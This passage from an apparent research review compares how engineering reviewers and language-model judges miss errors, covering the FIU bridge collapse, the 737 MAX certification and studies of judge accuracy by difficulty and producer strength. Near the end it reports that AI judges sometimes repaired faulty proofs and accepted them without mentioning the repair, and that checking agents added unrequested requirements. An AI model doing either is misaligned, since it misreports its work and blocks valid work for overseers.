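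A quarter is not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that checks catch, because engineers are more likely to remember a collapse than a mistake they corrected during routine checking. The survey also leaves out errors that nobody discovered because the structure had enough spare strength.

Matousek and Schneider, at ETH Zurich, considered whether more checking would have helped in about 800 cases of structural damage (*Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, 1976). They judged that the next person in the process could have found about a third of the errors by reading the documents carefully, and that additional checks could have found a little more than half.

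These estimates suggest that most of the errors were detectable. They do not measure how often a real check would detect them, because Matousek and Schneider already knew that something had failed and where to look, which makes errors easier to find. But every error in their collection had survived the checks made at the time, so these errors may have been harder to find than the ones checkers usually meet. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the data cannot show which is larger.

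Official investigations of single failures provide much more detail. They can establish what the evaluators looked at, what they left out and who decided how much they would do. Two investigations from 2019 are especially useful because both concerned designs that had unusual features and had been evaluated.

### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, the main span of a new pedestrian bridge at Florida International University (FIU) fell onto a busy road near Miami and killed six people. The builders had moved it into place five days earlier. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street*.

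The bridge's designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had chosen a concrete truss, a rare form for a bridge. A truss is a framework of straight members that share the load, and truss bridges usually have two side by side. The FIU bridge had only one, a single line of members down the middle that connected a concrete walkway to a concrete canopy. If an important connection failed, the load had no other path to the ground. A tall mast and a row of steel pipes were to make the finished bridge look cable-supported, but the truss would carry the load.

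The fatal mistake was in the design of the connection at the north end, where a diagonal member and a vertical one met the walkway. The diagonal pushed outwards as well as down, so the connection had to stop it from sliding along the surface where the builders had poured new concrete onto old. FIGG's engineers underestimated the force on the connection and overestimated its resistance. FIGG blamed the builders for leaving the old concrete too smooth, but the NTSB concluded that the connection would have been too weak even if they had roughened it properly.

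Florida's Department of Transportation required an independent firm to review complex bridges by doing its own analysis, with different software from the designer's. FIGG hired the firm Louis Berger, which lacked the state's qualification for reviewing this type of bridge. Louis Berger offered to do the work in ten weeks for $110,000, then agreed to seven weeks for $61,000. Its engineer told investigators that the original proposal had included an analysis of the connections, but that the two firms had not agreed on the time and money for it.

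The engineer modelled the completed bridge. Louis Berger certified the plans even though the review did not cover the connections between members or the stages of construction, including one in which the main span would stand by itself.

The main reason Louis Berger's review missed the error is that its scope excluded the connections, and money helps explain why. The problem was not too complex to check, since resistance to sliding is a standard calculation in bridge design, with a formula in the American design code. Novelty made the omission more dangerous, because neither firm could draw on a long record of similar bridges, and with a single truss the whole bridge depended on each connection. The reviewer's independence was also doubtful, because the designer chose it and negotiated its fee. But a reviewer chosen by the state would have missed the same error if its job had also excluded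 the connections.

We can't know whether the original $110,000 review would have caught the mistake, since the engineer might have repeated FIGG's assumptions. The investigation showed only that nobody independent tried to catch it.

The designers then had another chance to catch the mistake. Cracks appeared at the connection and grew after the move, until they were about 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's engineers met with the other organizations involved and assured them that the cracks raised no safety concern. The road stayed open, and a crew was tightening steel rods in the cracked diagonal, on FIGG's instructions, when the span fell. No independent engineer had reviewed this plan, so the people who had made the original mistake were checking their own work. Novelty may have contributed more directly here, because engineers who had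 seen similar trusses carry traffic or fail would have had a better idea of what the cracks meant. But cracks of that size would be alarming on any concrete bridge.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The evaluators of the Boeing 737 MAX never had a clear description of what they were meant to judge. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel published its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, in October 2019.

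It focuses on a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which affected the plane's handling when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

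The FAA cannot examine every part of an airliner equally closely, so it lets authorized Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf and pays more attention to new features. For an unusual feature, FAA staff may write an issue paper, a formal document that sets out the question and how the manufacturer will resolve it. So whether a feature counts as new affects who evaluates it and how thoroughly.

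The JATR panel considered MCAS new, although Boeing had not presented it that way and a military tanker based on its 767 already had a function with the same name. The two functions, and the way Boeing had implemented them, differed in important respects. For example, the tanker's version compared two sensors. The panel also considered it new to use the stabilizer to change how the controls felt, since pilots normally use it to balance the aircraft. It believed that if FAA staff had known all the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, and that writing one would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's other means of raising the nose.

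Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It first intended the system for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect such changes, and that none of the documents evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the information arrived in fragments, and the separate groups that received them had difficulty recognizing what they implied together.

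The split description best explains why the FAA missed the danger. The function isn't especially complex, and the danger can be explained in a short paragraph. The difficulty was in combining facts from different documents, as reviewers must do with the delocalized defects in Baum's experiment. A software reviewer can open the other file, but an FAA specialist may not have known that a relevant document had gone to another group.

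Novelty mattered mainly because Boeing's classification of MCAS hid it. An issue paper might have brought the facts together, so the effects of hidden novelty and scattered information are hard to separate completely. Lack of independence made both problems worse. The panel did not object to delegation itself, but it concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

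Even with a complete description, an evaluator could still have judged the hazard manageable by accepting the assumption in Boeing's safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognize and counter an unwanted movement of the stabilizer. The crews in the two crashes faced several other warnings at the same time, which made the problem harder to identify.

### Stretching a familiar design

The classification of MCAS fits an older theory about structural failures. Sibly and Walker (1977), in *Structural accidents and their causes*, examined bridge disasters including the collapses of the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state in 1940. They argued that such failures often follow a run of successes with one type of bridge. Engineers gradually make the type longer, lighter or more slender, until a bridge fails because of an effect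 they had never calculated, since it was too small to matter in earlier designs.

On this theory, the most dangerous designs are new in an important respect but look familiar, so people give them only routine checks. Voevodsky gave a similar explanation for why mathematicians overlook errors in arguments that look like ones they trust. A completely strange design might be safer, if people check it thoroughly because it is strange.

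Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer with the final say on the design of the Quebec Bridge, recommended lengthening its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. The designers did not properly recalculate the weight of the longer bridge. By the time Cooper learned that it was heavier than they had assumed, much of the steelwork was finished, and he accepted the higher stresses. The bridge collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers.

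A 2008 risk-management column in STRUCTURE magazine describes a tendency to fit familiar solutions to new problems, particularly when people regard the old solution as a success. Engineers may be especially prone to this mistake. The column also lists having more than two or three design variables among the conditions that produce technical mistakes and poor judgment. The columnist was surprised that a government-funded researcher had recommended checking calculations against drawings from other projects. That advice makes sense for a routine beam, where comparison with a past project can reveal a misplaced decimal point. But if the new design differs in a way that matters, the comparison may only provide false reassurance.

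Comparison with earlier projects can also show that a design departs too far from them. In 1938 Theodore Condron reviewed the plans for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge for a federal agency that was considering a loan. He compared its width and length with those of existing suspension bridges, saw that it was unusually narrow, and recommended widening it. But the designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on suspension bridges, and Condron eventually deferred to his theory and accepted the design. The deck twisted itself apart in a moderate wind four months after the bridge opened.

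A series of box-girder bridges, built from hollow beams of thin steel plates, collapsed around 1970. These were the next failures in Sibly and Walker's pattern, and governments changed the rules afterwards. According to IStructE, the London-based professional body for structural engineers, the British government set up the Merrison Committee, which produced an interim report in 1971 and a final one in 1973 with radically new rules for design and workmanship. Later engineers could therefore check for an effect that their predecessors had neglected, so a type of design can become easier to evaluate after it has failed.

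Sibly and Walker's evidence has serious weaknesses. They chose a handful of disasters, and not all of them fit the theory well. The official inquiry into the Tay Bridge found bad construction and maintenance as well as bad design, so the collapse was not simply the result of extending a successful type. The theory is also easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any large structure extends earlier practice in some respect. The George Washington Bridge in New York nearly doubled the record for a suspended span when it opened in 1931, and it still stands. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a shorter span but was extremely slender. Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, an evaluator who knew only that extending a design is dangerous might have worried more about the George Washington Bridge.

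Sibly and Walker also noticed that the disasters were about 30 years apart, perhaps because each generation of engineers forgot the lessons of the last. Henry Petroski, an engineer who popularized the theory, used the pattern to anticipate another major failure around 2000. London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000 and closed within days because it swayed under pedestrians, but it did not collapse. With so few disasters, the regular interval may be a coincidence. The FIU bridge fits the theory less well than MCAS does, because its single concrete truss departed from common designs rather than extending a line of successful ones.

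A collection of disasters, however well investigated, cannot show how often evaluators miss errors in unusual designs, because it leaves out the designs that did not fail. Suppose engineers build 10,000 ordinary bridges and 100 unusual ones, and undetected errors bring down one in 1,000 of the ordinary bridges and one in 100 of the unusual ones. There will be ten ordinary collapses and one unusual collapse. Someone who studied all 11 might conclude that novelty hardly matters, although the unusual bridges were ten times as likely to fall. A book about the most interesting collapses might cover mainly unusual bridges and lead its readers to the opposite conclusion.

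The same problem affects *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures*, which scores 23 major accidents on a list of possible warning signs and ranks the accidents by how "inevitable" they were. Human error dominates the results. But a warning sign found in every accident could also be present in thousands of sound buildings, and people who know that a structure fell may rate its warning signs as more serious.

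Even a complete count of collapses would not measure evaluator error, because designers may also make more mistakes in unusual work. Safety margins keep some of the mistakes that checkers miss from causing a collapse. Unusual designs also often receive extra checks. Florida required an independent review of the FIU bridge because of its complexity, and British highway rules require a separate organization to check the most complex or unusual structures. If those structures failed no more often than ordinary ones, the extra checks might be the reason.

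## Language-model judges on problems of graded difficulty

Error rates are much easier to measure for language-model judges than for the people who check bridges or aircraft. Researchers can have models attempt thousands of problems with known answers and count how often a judge accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. They can also change the problem, the model answering it and the judge one at a time, which is hardly possible with referees or engineers.

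### Harder problems and false rejections

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). About half were mathematics, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and the rest tested college-level knowledge or reasoning in ordinary language. GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models each attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the models. This measure depends on what models of that generation could do, and may have little relation to the length of the answer.

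Each model then judged answers from all 15. A judge read the problem and one answer with its working, but not the answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers chose eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible.

Judges rejected more right answers as problems got harder, in every subject and model family. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that GPT-4o rejected 0.6% of the right answers in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers showed no steady trend. Together these results suggest that judges became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, because judges that had only become stricter would also have accepted fewer wrong answers.

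Some of GPT-4o's rejections were probably fair, because right answers to hard multiple-choice questions are more often lucky guesses with bad reasoning. Problems with mistakes in the answer key also tend to be classed among the "hardest", because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. But most right answers to hard problems come from strong producers, whose right answers judges accept slightly more readily, so the mix of producers may hide part of the trend.

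When two of the models instead reasoned at length before answering, as most leading models now do, both error rates rose with difficulty. The flat trend in false acceptances may therefore apply only to judges that reason briefly.

### Judges that solve the problem themselves

Zhou and colleagues propose that a judge often works out its own answer and compares the producer's answer with it. If the judge's answer is wrong, a correct answer looks like a mistake. Judges get more answers wrong on harder problems, so they reject more correct answers from the producer.

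To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read the reasoning behind GPT-4o's false rejections. On hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, a large share that still leaves most of them unexplained. Checking how often GPT-4o made such mistakes when it accepted right answers would also help, since a judge can make a mistake in its own working and still reach the right verdict.

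The proposal does explain why judges did worse than random guessing on the hardest problems in ordinary-language reasoning, some of which had only three possible answers. Suppose a judge's own answer to a three-option problem is always one of the two wrong options. It rejects every right answer, because none matches its own, and accepts about half of the wrong answers, because they do match. Its average accuracy over right and wrong answers is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten options, the same judge would accept only one wrong answer in nine, and its average would be 44%. In mathematics, where the possible answers are unlimited, it would reject nearly everything and score close to 50%.

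Better evidence comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that controlled which answer the judge used for comparison. The researchers collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. Financial professionals wrote the finance questions and graded the responses to them. Each of these questions took about an hour to create and verify. Graders marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, so lucky guesses are less of a problem than in Zhou's data.

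Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, the judge saw a right and a wrong response to the same question and chose between them. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders as Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference answer supplied to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
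|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions it could not answer, and giving it its own wrong answer seems to have made it worse. When it had a correct answer to compare against, it judged responses to these questions nearly as well as responses to the questions it could answer. It could therefore follow the responses well enough, but had lacked a correct answer to check them against.

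Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges reference answers that people had altered to make them wrong. When the judges assessed single responses to questions GPT-4o could answer, their average agreement with the graders fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. The drop came mainly from judges rejecting more correct responses, as Zhou's explanation predicts. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not cause a similar drop.

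Reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed worked almost as well as those written by people. But people still need to check the model's answers. When the researchers reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, they found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. There is also no confirmed reference answer for a problem that nobody has solved.

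### Wrong answers from stronger producers

Judges also tend to miss more wrong answers when the producer is stronger. To compare producers fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every producer had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak producer, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Detection rates also fell with producer strength in the other two subjects and for nearly every judge, including the two that reasoned at length.

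Weak producers contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors, or stop without giving an answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong answers from all 15 models for these faults and found fewer of them as producers got stronger. A strong producer is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently. To catch that error, the judge has to detect the missing case in an argument whose steps follow from one another.

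Lu and colleagues found that judges are more lenient towards producers similar to themselves. This may explain some of the drop from 68% to 17%, since the judge and the stronger producer are both Qwen models. But it can't be the main cause, because judges from other families showed the same decline.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models that produce answers, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to give the least useful explanations for telling whether an answer was right. The difference came mainly from their wrong answers.

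Filtering out answers that a judge marks wrong helps weaker producers more, because errors by strong producers are hard to catch. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check answers to a set of fairly easy maths problems and discard those it judged wrong. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards.

The effect of producer strength also appears when the judge is not a language model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. The evaluator was HumanEval's original set of tests, and a much larger set determined which programs were correct. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Every program was run on the same tests,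 but GPT-4o presumably wrote few programs with blatant bugs, so a larger share of its wrong programs had bugs that the original tests did not cover.

### Lower sensitivity or a lower threshold

Iyengar's results for reward models suggest another interpretation. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and the user decides how high a score is good enough. Iyengar compared answers by Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the stronger producer's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. When Iyengar instead set a separate passing score for each producer, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance.

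The reward models gave higher scores to everything the stronger producer wrote, whether right or wrong, so a fixed passing score was too lenient for that producer. The models were no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The same could be true of much of the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 80% of the weak producer's right answers and 99% of the strong producer's, its sensitivity, d′, would be about 1.3 for both, and the whole fall in detection from 68% to 17% would come from a lower threshold for accepting answers. These rates are plausible because most judges in the experiment accepted more than 70% of right answers, and nearly all of those from the strongest producers.

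A judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" is harder to adjust than one with a passing score, but several of the same researchers later did it in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They recorded the judge's internal activity just before it correctly rejected a faulty step and just before it wrongly accepted one. Adding the difference to the judge's activity as it read new solutions made it stricter. It caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions, as a judge with a higher passing score would. To improve on both, the researchers had to first estimate whether each solution was correct, then make the judge stricter or more lenient accordingly.

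Iyengar compared only two producers from one family, on one maths benchmark, and counted how many reward models changed direction. That count gives little information about the size of any remaining difference. Resetting the threshold also requires somebody to confirm a sample of right answers from each new producer, which gets harder as producers move on to problems that few people can solve.

### Conflicting evidence on difficulty

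Iyengar also measured how error varies with the question. Eight language-model judges assessed Llama-3.1-70B's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Iyengar reports that "difficulty" had a correlation of 0.54 with acceptance of right answers and 0.65 with acceptance of wrong answers.

These correlations almost certainly mean that judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, on easier questions. Taken literally, they would mean the opposite, but Iyengar's method represents difficulty by the rate at which the producer solves a question, so a high value means an easy question. The paper also describes a judge of software patches as more lenient on easy tasks and says this is the same pattern.

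On this reading, both studies found more false rejections on harder problems, but their results differ on false acceptances. These became less common on harder questions in Iyengar's data, while Zhou and colleagues found no steady trend for ordinary judges and an increase for judges that reasoned at length. As questions got harder, Iyengar's judges seem to have become stricter, while Zhou's seem to have become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

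Differences between the two sets of answers could explain some of this conflict. Iyengar used one fairly strong producer, while Zhou and colleagues pooled answers from 15. In Zhou's data, most wrong answers to easy problems come from weak producers, whose errors are easy to catch. That would lower false acceptances on easy problems and could hide the leniency that Iyengar found. The GPQA correlations have a different weakness, because a producer that nearly always solves a question leaves few wrong answers from which to calculate an error rate.

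The proposal by Zhou and colleagues does not explain why Iyengar's judges accepted more wrong answers on easy questions, since a judge that solves the problem and compares answers should do best on those. Perhaps judges respond partly to how manageable a question looks. Iyengar's analysis of software patches supports this idea. A judge's average score for the patches for a task correlated at 0.59 with the share of those patches that worked. When one working patch and one faulty patch were drawn at random from the whole collection, the working one had the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 75% when both were for the same task. So a little of the judge's apparent skill at recognizing good patches came from recognizing easy tasks.

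### When a better judge helps

Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, judges that solved more problems made fewer errors, as we would expect if judges fail because they can't solve the problem. This pattern did not hold on the hardest problems. They scored each judge by averaging the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

On problems of medium difficulty, which models solved 40% to 50% of the time, this score rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, which models solved 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off near 65%. In the other two subjects, the judge's ability made almost no difference on hard problems. On easy maths problems, two models that could both solve nearly everything still differed by about 10 points as judges, so a judge that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake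 in someone else's solution.

The plateau may reflect the limits of the models in the experiment. Even a strong judge such as Qwen3-32B solved only about 60% of the maths problems that models solved 20% to 30% of the time. A judge that solved nearly all of them might do much better.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested stronger models on harder work. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or lacked enough justification.

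On the same kind of average, GPT-5 scored 87% when judging individual steps and 90% when judging whole solutions. These figures are well above the plateau in Zhou's experiment, although the problems and the grading differ. Many of the other 28 judges did poorly. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Its d′ was therefore about 1.0, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5, so it was worse at telling right steps from wrong ones as well as much more lenient.

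In Zhou's experiment, a judge's lack of ability led mainly to false rejections, while on Hard2Verify it led to false acceptances. The type of problem may explain the difference. Nearly four-fifths of the Hard2Verify samples are open-ended, and many ask for a proof, so a judge often has no final answer to compare with its own. It has to look for a flaw in the argument, and if it finds none, it accepts the step. In one case, a solution claimed that an equation always held but proved it for only one value. The human grader caught the error, but the judge accepted the step without comment.

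How easily the judges caught errors also depended on which model produced the solution. They most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three producers, with 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. As judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, although GPT-5 had produced more entirely correct solutions. A producer's strength is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

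Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three producers judge its own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right when solving, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But that share is easy to exceed, because a judge can match it by accepting every step. A judge does better if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones.

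### Mistakes that judges share

Judges' mistakes overlap, as those of the *BMJ*'s referees did, which limits how much a majority vote among several judges can help. On MATH-500, judges accepted an average of 51% of Llama-3.1-70B's wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently and every wrong answer had been equally hard to detect, about 15% of those answers would have fooled at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers did.

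A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most judges make. Iyengar simulated nine calls to randomly chosen judges and followed the majority. On MATH-500, the acceptance rate rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. But on GPQA, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Users can't assume that extra votes will help until they have tested the judges on the same kind of work.

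Judges also share false rejections. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish real academic citations from fabricated ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B assessed the same 1,119 citations and both misjudged 274 of them, mostly real citations that they mistook for fabrications. Given each model's error rate, independent errors would have overlapped on no more than about 134 citations. Both models also missed the same 30 fabricated citations.

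Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models together count as about two independent votes. A correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of every pair of judges would have this effect. Some of this correlation may come from similar training, but the work being judged also matters, since an orderly argument with one missing case will mislead many readers.

Asking the same model repeatedly can also bring little improvement. Pandit and colleagues took up to 16 quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model, and found that the majority was hardly better than a single judgment. Letting the model reason longer before a single judgment helped much more, raising its score from 60 to 71 out of 100 on a measure that combines both error rates.

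Changing the method of judging may make errors overlap less. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, have a model rewrite each solution as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification. Separate judges then decide whether each justification covers everything that changed in its step. On 185 expert-level questions, this method and ordinary judging of the whole answer were about equally precise when they accepted the same number of answers. But of the questions on which at least one method failed, both failed on only 14% to 36%, depending on the judge.

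### Judges from 2026

Most of the models in Zhou's experiment were out of date by 2026, and newer judges do better on many of the older tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that most of its families of proof-checking problems were easy for the best models. Every model was still less accurate on the incorrect proofs than on the whole set. Weak judges can also err by rejecting too much. DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker models, rejected all 247 correct proofs.

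*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares small open-weight judges with leading models. The small judges missed more errors but did not reject more correct proofs. When judges missed an error, they often repeated the faulty reasoning as if they had checked it. In other cases they repaired the proof with their own argument, then accepted the proof without mentioning the repair. Judges of every size did both. Solving the problem can mislead a judge in this second way too, because its own correct argument hides the producer's mistake. A stricter prompt brought missed errors close to zero for most models, but some of them may have been rejecting nearly every proof.

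The kind of error still matters a great deal. Saldivar and Slivinski planted errors in 95 solutions from 15 fields. Judges that read the whole solution caught 83% of the errors, and judges that worked step by step caught 95%. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, assumptions that a solution uses but never states. Whole-solution judges caught 62.5% of these and step-by-step judges caught 90.6%. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, which a judge can find by looking at a single line. A hidden premise is harder to spot because the judge has to compare what a step needs with everything established so far, much as Baum's code reviewers had to compare distant parts of a program.

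Judges are less accurate on harder items, though the drop is smaller for the best judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which general-purpose models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

False rejections persist when models write a checking program instead of giving a verdict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had AI agents write programs to check solutions to a task, using only the information available to someone solving it. In all 36 combinations of model and software tested, the programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections in the records it analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, often because the agent had added a requirement not in the task. Testing each program on a known valid solution would expose this fault, but no such solution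 is available for an unsolved problem.

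## Language-model judges on open-ended and unfamiliar work

Much of the work that people want models to judge, such as research proposals, essays and charts, has no answer key. Researchers usually test model judges on such work by comparing them with human raters. When the two disagree, the judge may have made a mistake, the rater may have missed something, or they may have applied different standards. If the work is new to its field, the raters may also misjudge it.

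### Answers that divide the judges

Even with an answer key, judges can disagree about whether an answer matches it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Given the correct answers, the judges marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers right or wrong on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

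The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy overall but only 64.4% on the 47 cases that the researchers called ambiguous, meaning that fewer than 90% of the judge designs gave the same verdict. The researchers settled these cases by hand, so an error on one means that a judge disagreed with them. For the other 553 cases, they took the judges' majority verdict as the truth.

These definitions create much of the gap. All 60 designs agreed on 429 cases, so their accuracy there was 100% even if they all made the same mistake. On the ambiguous cases, average accuracy had to be below 90%, because more than a tenth of the designs dissented on each one. So the two figures can't measure how much ambiguity increases error.

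Accuracy on the ambiguous cases varied widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 33.7% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 81.4%, while the other eight models scored between 60% and 73%. False acceptances made up 78% of the errors on these cases. With one of the prompts, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly accepted an average of 32 of the 47 answers, so at least 32 were wrong. With that many wrong answers, even a judge with equal rates of false acceptance and false rejection would have made mostly false acceptances, so the 78% figure doesn't show that the judges were generally lenient.

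Longer prompts seem to have raised the judges' threshold for acceptance without improving their ability to tell good work from bad. Across all 600 cases, false acceptances fell from 81% of errors with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest, while accuracy went from 96.6% to 96.0%.

Ambiguity in this experiment differs from novelty because the judges had the correct answer in front of them and never had to decide whether an unfamiliar idea was good.

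### Cases that people and models find hard

A supervisor might save time by checking a model's verdicts only on work that looks hard to judge. This works only if people and models have trouble with the same cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

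A low rating does not mean that a summary was hard to judge, since everyone may agree that it is bad. The researchers therefore used a statistical model from educational testing to predict each rating:

ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

P(c) is the probability that a rater gives the score c, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's strictness, δ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and τ is the difficulty of moving up from c to c + 1. The team fitted the model separately to the ratings from people and from language models. They measured how far each rating was from its predicted value and averaged these distances over the raters in each group. A large average means the ratings were erratic in ways that quality and strictness don't explain.

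People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which cases were hard (0.09). When the team compared the three expert raters with only the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69 but the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09, so the smaller models did not cause the low agreement about difficulty.

An average over a few raters is noisy, which would lower the second correlation even if both groups struggled with the same cases. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the differences between criteria. The researchers called a case hard if its average distance was above the group's median. For consistency, 75% of the ratings were hard for models and 51% for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking consistency means comparing the summary with the article, so the models may again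 have had trouble combining information from different places, as they did with hidden premises and bugs that span several files.

"Hard" here means that ratings were erratic, not that they were wrong, so a summary counts as easy if every model makes the same mistake about it.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that model judges share many mistakes. They compared several judges on about 5,000 ratings from seven sets of human-judged work, including essays, dialogues and answers to questions. On every set with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For essays by English learners, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people was 0.50.

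One of the judges, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% that independent errors would produce. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors. The researchers had expected Jev to make different mistakes from ordinary language models because it works differently.

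Some of the errors may come from differing standards. On most of the graded sets, Jev and the language models gave lower average ratings than people did, perhaps because the written criteria left out conventions that the human raters shared. The human ratings are also an unreliable reference for some kinds of work. For whole dialogues, the judges agreed with the human ratings slightly more (0.35) than the human raters agreed with one another (0.29).

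### Model reviewers and novel papers

Models that review research papers usually give higher ratings than people do, which makes it harder to tell how they respond to novelty. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares ratings of 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. The models gave an average rating of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers, and the gap was smaller for papers that people rated highly.

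*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found a much larger gap. Nine open-weight models were given the full text of papers that human reviewers had already scored, and their average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, about 3 to 5 points higher than the human scores. The models' scores were typically within about a point of the human score for papers that people rated 7 or more, but 4.5 to 6.2 points too high for papers rated 3 or less. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would show roughly the same pattern, so the closer match on highly rated papers doesn't show that the models are good at recognizing strong papers.

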